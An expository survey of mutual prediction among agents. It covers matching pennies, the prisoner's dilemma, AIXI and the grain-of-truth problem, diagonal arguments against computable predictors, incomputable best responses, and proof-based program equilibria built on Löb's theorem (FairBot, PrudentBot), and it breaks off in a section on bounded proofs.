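# Agents that predict each other: why there is no general theory of computation for mutual prediction, and what partial theories achieve

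## What would a theory of agents that predict each other have to provide?

Mutual prediction arises when two or more agents act in the same environment and the best action for each depends on what the others do. An agent here is anything that observes, chooses actions and receives rewards, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Each agent has to forecast the others, and they act on their forecasts of it, so a forecast can change the action it predicts. Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter developed an idealised theory of prediction and choice for a single agent in a world that does not predict it. Researchers disagree about whether an equally general theory exists for several agents.

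### Two games

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which a prediction can make itself false. Two players each lay down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. If the coins match, one player, the matcher, gets 1 and the other, the mismatcher, gets 0. If the coins differ, the payoffs are reversed. Suppose both players read a forecast that the mismatcher will play heads. The matcher plays heads to match the forecast coin. The mismatcher can work this out and plays tails, so the forecast is false. A forecast of tails fails in the same way.

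If the players forecast probabilities, both can act on their forecasts and leave them correct, but only when each expects the other to play heads with probability 1/2. Suppose the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. The matcher then earns q on average by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. If q is above 1/2, the matcher does better by always playing heads, which gives the mismatcher a reason to play tails instead. The same reasoning rules out every q below 1/2. A set of predictions that remains correct once every agent has acted on it is called a fixed point. In this game, a player at the fixed point earns 1/2 on average whatever they do, so self-interest gives them no reason to play heads and tails with equal probability, although the other player's forecast is correct only if they do.

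In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. If the players meet once and choose independently, predicting the other's choice doesn't help, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Prediction matters when one player's action can depend on what the other is likely to do, for example because the game repeats or because the players are programs that can inspect each other.

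Suppose two players each cooperate exactly when they predict that the other will cooperate. If both predict cooperation, both cooperate and get 3 each. If both predict defection, both defect and get 1 each. The predictions are correct in both cases, so this pair has two consistent forecasts, whereas matching pennies has none in definite terms. The players' rule doesn't determine which forecast they make. If one predicts cooperation and the other predicts defection, the player who predicted cooperation cooperates alone and gets 0.

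In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern described the endless regress of matching pennies using a story about Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2023) traces research on iterated reasoning about other players to this passage, which came some years before the Keynesian "beauty contest" that others often cite as the origin. Holmes, fleeing Moriarty, takes the train for Dover but gets off at a station on the way because he expects Moriarty to overtake him by a special train. A cleverer Moriarty would have gone to the intermediate station, a Holmes who foresaw that would have stayed on to Dover, and so on without end. If a capture is worth 1 to Moriarty and an escape is worth 1 to Holmes, this is matching pennies, with the choice of station replacing the choice of heads or tails. Morgenstern thought that the two might reason for so long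 that they could not act.

In a 1935 article, Morgenstern attacked the assumption that everyone has perfect foresight, which economists treated as a precondition of general equilibrium. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) revives his critique against present-day macroeconomics and includes a translation of the main passages. Morgenstern called unlimited foresight a nonsensical premise. He added that each person in such an economy would have to master economic theory, so the theory would already have to exist inside the economy it studies. A version of this problem also limits the modern theory of a single agent, where the predictor has to fit inside what it predicts.

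### Policies, responses and mixtures

An agent's history is the list of everything it has done and observed so far. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, gives the probability of each possible next action after each history. Tit-for-tat, a policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. After a history in which the other player cooperated and then defected, tit-for-tat defects with probability 1.

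In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) use the term "subjective environment" for the game together with the policies of all the agents other than the one facing it. Against tit-for-tat, the subjective environment is a small machine that stores one round. If the agent cooperated in the previous round, its reward is 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If it defected, the rewards are 0 and 1. The agent doesn't need to know that the environment contains another player. Once the other agents have settled on their policies, a game is therefore an ordinary problem for one agent, but the difficulty is that they may have chosen those policies by predicting that agent.

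A best response is a policy that earns the most expected reward against the other agents' given policies, and an ε-best response earns within ε of that maximum. For example, playing tails is an ε-best response with ε = 0.02 for the matcher in matching pennies when the opponent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. If each is only an ε-best response, the set is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to toss fair coins, and the only one of a single prisoner's dilemma is for both to defect.

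Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can add equilibria. Suppose each player gets 3 per round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. If each round counts γ times as much as the round before it, with γ below 1, permanent cooperation against grim trigger earns 3/(1 − γ), and immediate defection earns at most 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation therefore does at least as well whenever γ is 1/2 or more. Two players using grim trigger are then in equilibrium, and so are two players who always defect.

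A Bayesian mixture is a prediction formed by averaging the predictions of several hypotheses, each weighted by its current probability. Suppose the mismatcher starts with equal weights on two hypotheses about the matcher, that it always plays heads or that it tosses a fair coin each round. The mixture gives heads a probability of 3/4. After one head, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3 and the forecast rises to 5/6; after a second head, it is 9/10. If the matcher actually alternates between heads and tails, the first tail rules out the always-heads hypothesis and the forecast stays at 1/2 forever, although a player who knew the pattern could win every round. More evidence does not correct the forecast, because the prior (the starting weights) lacks a grain of truth, meaning that it gives zero probability to the matcher's actual strategy.

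### What a machine can compute

A Turing machine is the standard idealised model of a computer, with a finite program and unlimited memory. A probabilistic Turing machine can also toss coins. A Turing machine can run tit-for-tat or any other policy that somebody could write as ordinary software. No Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. An oracle is an imagined device that a program can query for answers it could not compute itself. A halting oracle correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop.

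Numbers that a program cannot compute outright may still be within its reach in a weaker sense.

| Level | What a program can deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The value, to any accuracy the user names, in finite time | Tit-for-tat's average reward over 100 rounds against a player who tosses a fair coin |
| Lower semicomputable | Lower bounds that rise towards the value, with no way to tell how much is missing | The probability that a coin-tossing program ever prints "heads": try more and more coin sequences for longer and longer, and add up those that have produced the word |
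| Limit-computable | Guesses that converge to the value but may move up or down on the way, with no way to tell how close they are | The ratio of two probabilities of the lower semicomputable kind, such as the chance that a program prints "heads" second given that it printed "heads" first |

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, compares a limit-computable function to an algorithm that the user can stop at any time. The algorithm's current answer is close to the true value if it has run for long enough, but the user does not know whether it has. If a function is not limit-computable, an ordinary machine cannot compute answers that converge to its values.

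### The theory for a single agent

Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, describes how to predict a sequence of symbols without knowing what produces it. The forecaster uses a Bayesian mixture over all programs, in which a program n bits long gets the weight 2^(−n), so shorter programs count for more. The probability M(x) of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. After seeing x, the forecaster gives the symbol a a probability of M(xa)/M(x) of coming next.

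If a 100-bit program produces the sequence, the forecaster will assign the actual next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, however long the sequence runs. M(x) can never fall below 2^(−100), because that program always contributes its own weight. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities the forecaster assigned to each symbol in turn, so each probability of 1/2 or less at least halves it.

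Hutter extended the theory from forecasting to action in 2000. His agent, AIXI, uses a weighted mixture of all computable environments, which are programs that take in actions and return observations and rewards. In each round, AIXI reweights these programs based on its past actions, observations and rewards. It then calculates the average discounted future reward of every possible plan under the mixture and takes the first action of the best plan.

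The theory is weaker on action than on forecasting. Leike showed that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI following a poor policy for as long as that policy yields some reward, and he recommends AIXI as an abstract description of an intelligent agent rather than a plan for building one. Still, AIXI is a complete account of how an agent with unlimited computation could learn about a world, knowing only that a program could generate it.

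### Why the theory has no place for a second AIXI

A game of matching pennies against Solomonoff's forecaster M shows where the account fails. Suppose M and its forecasts are computable. The mismatcher can then use a program that computes M's forecast from the coins played so far and plays the side with the lower probability. Every coin now has a forecast probability of at most 1/2, so after t rounds M assigns the whole sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t). But if the program is n bits long, M always assigns its coins a probability of at least 2^(−n). These bounds contradict each other after n + 1 rounds, so M is not computable, even though it predicts computable processes well. Building a program that consults a prediction of itself and does the opposite is called diagonalisation, and Leike uses it in this form to prove the result.

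Leike proves that AIXI is also incomputable and finds that policies within ε of its performance are limit-computable. Exact AIXI is harder to compute because it has to determine whether two actions are equally good, and approximating their values ever more closely cannot settle that.

If AIXI plays against a second AIXI, the first one's environment contains an incomputable policy, while all its hypotheses are computable environments. The hypothesis "my opponent is another AIXI" is therefore not in its mixture, and no evidence can give it weight. The first AIXI might still play well, because some program in the mixture may imitate the second one well over a long stretch. But the guarantee no longer applies, because it depends on the true environment having a positive weight from the start.

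A larger class of hypotheses has the same problem. If every hypothesis may use a halting oracle, the class includes near-optimal versions of the original AIXI. But the diagonal argument then applies to programs with that oracle, so the new agent, which mixes over all of them, is again outside its own class. Leike notes that a Bayesian agent usually needs more computational power than its environment has. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that use the same oracle, are an attempt to avoid this regress.

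Practical learning methods face a problem that AIXI avoids. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard theory of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, assumes an environment whose rules stay the same. Other agents that learn will break that assumption. AIXI does not need it, because a program can describe rules that change. Meulemans and colleagues also object to a second assumption, which AIXI does share, that the agent stands outside the world it predicts. AIXI's hypotheses therefore describe the rest of the world but not AIXI itself.

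### Six requirements

The literature has no agreed list of what a theory of mutual prediction must achieve. Six requirements cover most of what researchers ask for.

The theory should apply to *a broad class of agents*. A single Nash equilibrium, with one policy for each player, is trivially consistent, as Wyeth and colleagues remark. But it doesn't help a player whose opponent follows any other policy. The class of all policies is too broad, because it is uncountable and no prior can give every policy in it a positive weight. The usual target is a class in between that includes every policy a computer could carry out.

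That class should be *closed under best response*. If an agent is uncertain which policies in the class it faces and plays as well as it can given that uncertainty, its own policy should also be in the class. AIXI fails this condition, and finding a large class that meets it is the grain of truth problem. Without closure, a theory that holds for naive players stops holding once one of them applies it.

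Agents should also *learn their forecasts from experience*. In an equilibrium, every forecast is already right, and Wyeth and colleagues object that it is unclear why players should learn to play any particular equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a newcomer may face an opponent who plays grim trigger or one who always defects, and can tell which only from the history of play.

An agent can predict its opponent accurately and still play badly. A player who opens with a defection against grim trigger will soon predict the opponent perfectly, because the opponent will then defect forever. The player's best response from then on is to defect too, which earns 1 per round instead of the 3 that was available before. Leike describes a general form of this dilemma, in which some mistakes are irreversible and an agent that explores enough to become optimal in the long run will also make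 them. Researchers also disagree about what good play is. In a single prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of one program, classical game theory prescribes defection, but Meulemans and colleagues defend cooperation, arguing that the copy will make the same choice.

Standards vary most for *feasible computation*. Holmes has to decide before the train leaves. Leike sets aside limits on computing time to study the underlying problems, and asks only that an ideal agent be limit-computable, so that an ordinary program can approach it. Such a program could still take longer than the age of the universe to reach a useful answer. A stricter standard would require a good action within a known time.

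Finally, the agents should need *no prior agreement*. The two players who cooperate when they predict cooperation do well only if they both reach the same one of their two fixed points. A theory that assumes they share the same initial beliefs, the same oracle or the same choice of equilibrium assumes part of what it was meant to explain. Some common ground, such as the rules of the game, may be unavoidable, so this requirement is a matter of degree.

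How many of the six requirements a theory must meet depends on its purpose. Wyeth and colleagues present their construction as "a formal and general solution" to the grain of truth problem. They require convergence to approximate equilibrium, limit-computability, and a class that contains all computable policies and the best responses of agents uncertain which policies in the class they face. They do not require speed. Meulemans and colleagues add a requirement outside the six, that an agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Schipper and Zhou want to explain how people behave in experiments, which does not require closure. Each player in their model believes the others reason less deeply than that player does, so in any match between two such players at least one is wrong about the other.

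## Why can two programs not simply simulate each other?

The most direct way to predict a program is to run it. If the players in a game are deterministic programs that can read each other's source code, each has all the information that determines the other's move. A universal Turing machine can run any program given its description, so one program can run another as part of its own computation. This method works as long as only one player uses it.

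### Two programs that wait for each other

Suppose two programs play one round of matching pennies. Each receives the other's source code as input and runs it to predict the other's move. Program A, the matcher, then plays the same side of the coin, and program B, the mismatcher, plays the opposite side. Each can also obtain its own code to pass to the opponent it runs, by a standard construction, Kleene's second recursion theorem.

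1. The game starts A with B's code as input. Before choosing a coin, A starts a copy of B and gives it A's code.
2. Before choosing a coin, the copy of B starts a copy of A and gives it B's code.
3. The copy of A has the same instructions and the same input as the original A in step 1, so it starts another copy of B.
4. The new copy of B does what the copy in step 2 did, and so on.

No copy reaches the instruction that plays a coin, because each is waiting for a result from the next. On an ideal machine the chain grows forever, and on a real computer it fills the memory until the program crashes. A cannot halt. If it halted after s steps, those steps would include a complete run of A on the same input, which would take fewer than s steps. This is impossible because a deterministic program always takes the same number of steps on the same input.

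This proof does not depend on the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, two programs that each cooperate exactly when a simulation shows the other cooperating also run forever, although mutual cooperation would be consistent with both rules. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, objects that "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" is not an algorithm, and that it does not determine a single action when both players adopt it. The chain of simulations ends if each program has a small chance of acting immediately without simulating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, extend this method to games with three or more players.

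### An opponent that does the opposite

Two programs cannot simply simulate each other because neither would ever produce an answer. A predictor that always halts avoids this problem, but it is always wrong about some opponent.

The diagonal argument against a computable version of Solomonoff's forecaster works against any computable predictor P. The mismatcher's program runs a copy of P and plays the side with the lower predicted probability, or tails in a tie. This program always finishes because P does. A matcher who plays the side with the higher predicted probability, or heads in a tie, therefore loses every round.

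For example, suppose P estimates the probability of heads as (number of heads + 1)/(number of rounds + 2). Its first forecast is 1/2, so the mismatcher plays tails. The next forecast is 1/3, so the mismatcher plays heads. The forecast returns to 1/2, the mismatcher plays tails again, and the coins alternate forever. This sequence is easy to predict, but P never assigns the actual outcome a probability above 1/2. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but a mismatcher built around that predictor would produce a different sequence.

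Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam said a universal method of prediction should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern. The diagonal argument shows that no method can meet both conditions.

Forecasting in probabilities does not help. If P computes its probabilities only approximately, the mismatcher may be unable to tell whether a probability is exactly 1/2. But Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the mismatcher can estimate the probabilities as closely as it likes, which keeps P's success rate close to that of a random guess. A matcher who secretly tosses a fair coin will win half the rounds on average, but is no longer using a prediction.

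A third program with more time can run both P and the mismatcher and correctly predict every coin they play, so the mismatcher is unpredictable only for P. But when two programs simulate each other, neither ever plays a coin, so an observer has nothing to predict.

Rubinstein describes a program that runs its opponent's program, with its own source code as the input, and then plays something different from the result. If the opponent's program is meant to predict this program's move and halts with an answer, the answer is wrong. If the opponent's program never halts, neither does this one.

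### Can a machine be perfectly rational?

The economist Ken Binmore applied this reasoning to the foundations of game theory in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes a passage in which he imagines players who are Turing machines and exchange complete descriptions of themselves before the game. A perfectly rational machine ought to be able to predict the others from these descriptions. Binmore grants that a universal machine can do this, but says it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He concludes that perfect rationality, in this sense, is unattainable.

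Rubinstein asks when a player can have a program that makes a best response to every opposing program. The answer depends on what action a player takes if their program never halts, which game theory normally leaves out. If these default actions form a Nash equilibrium, each player has such a program. It runs the opponent's program and makes the best reply to the result. If the opponent's program never halts, neither does this one, and both players take their default actions. Rubinstein credits Binmore and a 1990 paper by Luca Anderlini with many of the ideas.

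The same reasoning applies to matching pennies. Suppose each player has a default coin that is played if their program never halts, and both defaults are heads. The matcher's program runs the opponent's program and copies its coin. If the opponent's program halts, the coins match. If it doesn't, neither program halts, both players play heads, and the coins match again, so the matcher always wins. If the mismatcher's default is tails instead, the mismatcher can always win with a program that runs the opponent's program and plays the opposite coin. The defaults therefore decide which player can guarantee a win, but no real referee could apply them, because the referee would have to wait forever to find out that a program never halts.

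In other games, an opponent can make every attempt at a best response fail, sometimes by accepting a lower payoff. In one of Rubinstein's examples, player 1's best response to action a is a, and its best response to b is c. Player 2's program runs player 1's program, then plays b if player 1 chose a and a if player 1 chose c, so player 1 never plays a best response. When player 1 chooses a, player 2 gets a payoff of 2 by playing b, but would have got 3 by playing a.

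A player who expects only rational opponents can ignore a program like that. Canning's *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992) shows that players whose algorithms are common knowledge can act rationally if they limit themselves to a natural subset of solvable games and to opponents who also use rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Canning also finds that rationality is possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own algorithm. This improves on Binmore's conclusion, but players must know which domain they are in before they can choose an algorithm, and two players who assume different domains have no guarantee of acting rationally.

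Excluding irrational opponents also has limited use for deterministic programs, as matching pennies shows. A mismatcher that does the opposite of what the matcher's program does is playing its best response, so the restriction does not exclude it.

### Opponents with no computable best response

The mismatcher in the diagonal argument defeats the predictor it contains, but some other program could beat the mismatcher. In other repeated games, a single computable opponent can prevent every program from getting a good result.

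Vicki Knoblauch proved this in 1994 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player's score is their long-run average reward. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, report that she constructed two computable strategies, one with no best response and another with a best response that no program can carry out.

Even without limits on computation, a player may have no best response. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) gives an example in which the opponent rewards delay. The longer a player waits before making a certain move, the larger the share of later rounds in which the opponent is generous. A player who never makes the move gets nothing extra, but whenever the player does make it, waiting one more round would have been better.

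The strategy whose best response is incomputable relies on a sorting task that no program can complete. Suppose every program is numbered and run on its own number. The task is to label each number "zero" if its program halts and prints 0, and "other" if its program halts and prints anything else. If the program never halts, either label is allowed. Now suppose program k could do this for every number, printing 1 for "zero" and 0 for "other". If k prints 0 when run on its own number, the correct label is "zero", so it should have printed 1. If it prints 1, the correct label is "other", so it should have printed 0.

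Dargaj and Simonsen turn this task into a strategy, with a technique that Nachbar and Zame used earlier. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent can treat rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as tests, and play grim trigger between them. In round 2^t, the player labels program t "zero" by cooperating or "other" by defecting. The opponent doesn't have the right label either, but after each round it runs the tested programs a little longer. If one of them halts with an output that contradicts its label, the opponent defects forever.

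With the usual rewards of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, a player who passes every test and otherwise cooperates averages 3, because the tests become too rare to affect the average. No program can pass every test, because it would then complete the sorting task, which no program can do. Every program therefore eventually faces permanent defection and averages at most 1. The opponent is an ordinary program and runs other programs only for a limited time.

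Fortnow and Whang construct a fast opponent of this kind for a prisoner's dilemma in which a defector gets 4 against a cooperator. Its computing time per round grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds played. The best possible player averages 4 against it, but no program averages more than 2.5. Even rare punishments lower the average this much because each one lasts about as long as the whole game up to that point.

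Matching pennies has no opponents of this kind. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that a game has them exactly when the opponent can choose an action that holds the player's reward below the highest in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent can do this by defecting. In matching pennies, the matcher can get 1 against heads and 1 against tails, so the mismatcher has no way to punish past moves. The matcher's best response to any computable strategy is to run it and play the same side. This is consistent with the diagonal argument, which shows that no single program beats every computable mismatcher.

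*Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) extends the incomputability result to a large class of games in which later rewards count for less, including the prisoner's dilemma. But if a player needs only an ε-best response and the discount is fixed, a program can always find one. It runs the opponent's program against every possible sequence of its own moves, up to a round after which the remaining rewards are worth less than ε in total. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, each round's reward lies between 0 and 5, and ε is 0.1, then 59 rounds are enough. A player with two actions would have to check 2^59 sequences, or about 6 × 10^17, which is more than most players could manage.

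### How long a predictor has to be

Legg uses program length to measure the limits of prediction. He says a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, and he defines the sequence's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity n or less must be at least about n bits long. Legg derives this from the diagonal argument. A program that does the opposite of what the predictor predicts consists of the predictor plus a fixed number of extra bits, c. The predictor never learns the sequence this program produces. If it learns every sequence of complexity n or less, that sequence must have complexity above n, so the predictor must be longer than n − c bits. Short predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence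 that starts with a million random bits and then continues with zeros forever.

This bound is nearly tight, because Legg also constructs a suitable predictor only slightly longer than n bits. This predictor stores the number of programs up to n bits long that keep producing output forever. It runs all programs of that length in parallel until this many have produced enough symbols, then follows one that agrees with the sequence so far. However, no algorithm can compute the stored number for every n. Legg also proves that for large enough n, no consistent formal system can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity n or less. He estimates this threshold to be on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system.

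If a population contains every program up to a certain length, its members cannot all learn to predict one another. For each predictor at least c bits shorter than the limit, the population also contains an opponent that does the opposite of what that predictor forecasts.

### Deadlines and finite memory

Real computers have finite memory and real players have deadlines, unlike the machines in the theorems, which can run forever. A deadline ends the regress, but the programs can still fail to predict each other. Suppose programs A and B from the start of this section stop simulating after 1,000 steps, and A then plays tails by default while B plays heads. Neither simulation finishes in time, because each program would have to simulate more than 1,000 steps of the other. Both play their defaults without having predicted anything, and A loses because it needed to match B.

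If A has 10,000 steps instead, it can simulate B until B runs out of time and plays heads, then play heads itself and win. A needs more time than B to do this, because simulating a program step by step takes at least as many steps as running it, plus a few more to act on the result. The two players cannot both simulate each other to the end, since each would have to take longer than the other.

A predictor need not carry out every step of its target. If a program counts to a million and then plays heads regardless, the predictor only has to read the last line. But no shortcut works against every opponent. Suppose all players must act within T steps, and a predictor leaves itself just enough time to act on its forecast. An opponent that contains the predictor can run it and do the opposite within T steps, plus the few needed to reverse the answer. Legg notes that his results carry over to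 limits on time, memory and other resources because reversing a single bit uses so little of them.

With enough extra time, even a short program can predict a broad class of opponents. Legg describes one that learns any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce. It runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps each. For n = 20, that is more than four trillion steps, while the target may use only about a million. Fortnow and Whang prove a similar result for matching pennies. Their computable player eventually wins every round against any opponent whose computing time per round stays within a fixed power of the number of rounds. It lists all such strategies, plays as if it faces the first until it loses a round, and then moves on to the next. The player cannot meet the same time limit, because if it did, an opponent could run a copy of it, do the opposite, and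 win every round while also staying within the limit.

Finite memory has a similar effect. A deterministic machine with b bits of memory and no further input has at most 2^b states, so if it runs for more than 2^b steps, it has repeated a state and will never halt. Another machine can therefore determine whether it halts by simulating it for that long, but this requires b bits to copy the target's memory and about b more to count the steps. Nachbar and Zame describe the corresponding problem for finite automata, which are programs with a fixed amount of memory. Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best response that an automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can work out what that response is, although a Turing machine always can.

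Rubinstein doubts that incomputability is the important limit on rational players. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, machine size and the ability to observe. The finite cases partly support him, because a large enough computer could solve any of them. But a player's opponent could use an equally large computer, and then neither player could be sure of predicting the other.

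These limits apply to predictors that must handle every opponent in a class, but particular pairs of programs can still predict each other. For example, two programs that play tit-for-tat can each predict the other's next action with very little computation, because that action depends only on the previous round and neither program runs the other.

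## Can agents reason about each other's source code instead of running it?

Two programs that simulate each other never halt, but a program can also predict its opponent by proving what the opponent's code will do. Such a proof can be far shorter than the computation it describes. Even if each of two programs cooperates only when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, both can find these proofs and cooperate.

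### Games between programs

Suppose Alice and Bob play a single prisoner's dilemma by submitting programs. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, treat the choice of a program as a move in a new game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that game. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, but R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had already described the simplest cooperative example.

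Their program cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Alice and Bob both submit it, each gets 3. If Bob switches to any other program, Alice's program defects and Bob gets at most 1, so he has no reason to switch. Unlike in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Bob can't switch to defecting without affecting what Alice does, because he would have to change the text that her program reads.

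Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with a clique of exact copies. This makes the equilibrium fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the program will defect against a version of itself with a different comment, a note that the computer ignores. One extra character therefore reduces both payoffs from 3 to 1. The players could add a list of acceptable programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

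### Löb's theorem

A more flexible program would cooperate with any opponent it can prove will cooperate. Working out what two such programs do when they meet requires a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for whole numbers. A numbering scheme can encode any program or proof as a number, so PA can also express statements about programs and proofs. Logicians write PA ⊢ p when PA proves p, and □p for the statement within PA that a proof of p exists.

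Löb's theorem concerns statements for which PA can prove that a proof would guarantee the truth. If PA proves "if p is provable, then p is true", then PA proves p itself. In symbols:

If PA ⊢ (□p → p), then PA ⊢ p.

This is surprising because "if p is provable, then p is true" seems like something PA should be able to prove for every p. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about prime numbers. If the hypothesis were false and PA proved "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove the hypothesis itself, which is false. In general, Löb's theorem means that PA can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" only when it can also prove p.

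The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that means "if PA proves this sentence, then p". The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists.

1. By construction, PA proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → p.
2. Any proof of ψ would give PA a proof of □ψ → p. It would also give PA a proof of □ψ, because PA can check that the proof of ψ is valid. Together these make p provable. PA can carry out this argument itself, so PA ⊢ □ψ → □p.
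3. The theorem assumes that PA ⊢ □p → p. Combining this with step 2 gives PA ⊢ □ψ → p.
4. By step 1, the statement □ψ → p is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ.
5. PA can check that proof, so PA ⊢ □ψ. With step 3, PA ⊢ p.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. Suppose Alice and Bob write versions of FairBot with different source code. Barasz and colleagues, who credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof, show that the two programs cooperate with each other.

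1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A. Both follow from reading the code, because each FairBot cooperates if a proof of the other's cooperation exists.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and". This combines the two parts of step 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof that both cooperate contains a proof about each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from steps 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

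Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected each program to wait for the other until both stopped waiting and defected. But FairBot searches for a proof instead of waiting for its opponent to act, and the five steps show that such a proof exists without following the regress from one program to the other.

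Two FairBots are also in equilibrium, provided that PA proves only true statements. If Bob's program defects against Alice's FairBot, no proof of its cooperation exists, so FairBot defects and Bob gets 1. If it cooperates, Bob gets at most 3. Critch argues that it is logically impossible for Bob's FairBot to do better by printing "defect" at the last moment, after Alice's has found a proof that it cooperates. A program that did so would have different code, and Alice's FairBot would find no such proof.

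The same argument leads to defection if the programs look for proof of defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots both defect because, by Löb's theorem, each can prove that the other defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent for players who cooperate when they predict cooperation. Replacing prediction with proof leaves only one of these outcomes, and which one depends on whether the players need proof to cooperate or to defect.

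Barasz and colleagues prove that this holds for a class of programs they call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler modal agents. Any two modal agents have exactly one outcome, which an ordinary computer program can calculate from their definitions. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it reacts to the text of its opponent's code rather than to its behaviour.

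### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, because many things that might count as CooperateBots in real life are not people. Their example is a cold virus that cooperates with its host by not making them dangerously ill. Few people would feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading the virus to their friends.

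PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if two conditions hold. PA must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a slightly stronger system, PA+1, must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition. The table shows what each program on the left earns against each opponent at the top.

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
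|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot needs a stronger system than PA to verify that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because FairBot defects only when PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. DefectBot never cooperates, and proving that PA has no proof of a false statement amounts to proving that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, so it can verify that FairBot finds no proof. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it could not even cooperate with itself.

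Modal agents also need the test against a third program if they are to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent checks only how its opponent acts towards it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with such an agent, so it cannot tell them apart.

### Proofs of limited length

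These versions of FairBot and PrudentBot consider proofs of any length, so no computer could finish the search when no proof exists. Critch's version of FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem does not directly apply to this program, because the argument might need a proof longer than k characters.

Critch's bounded theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, such as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". Suppose a formal system proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. The system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

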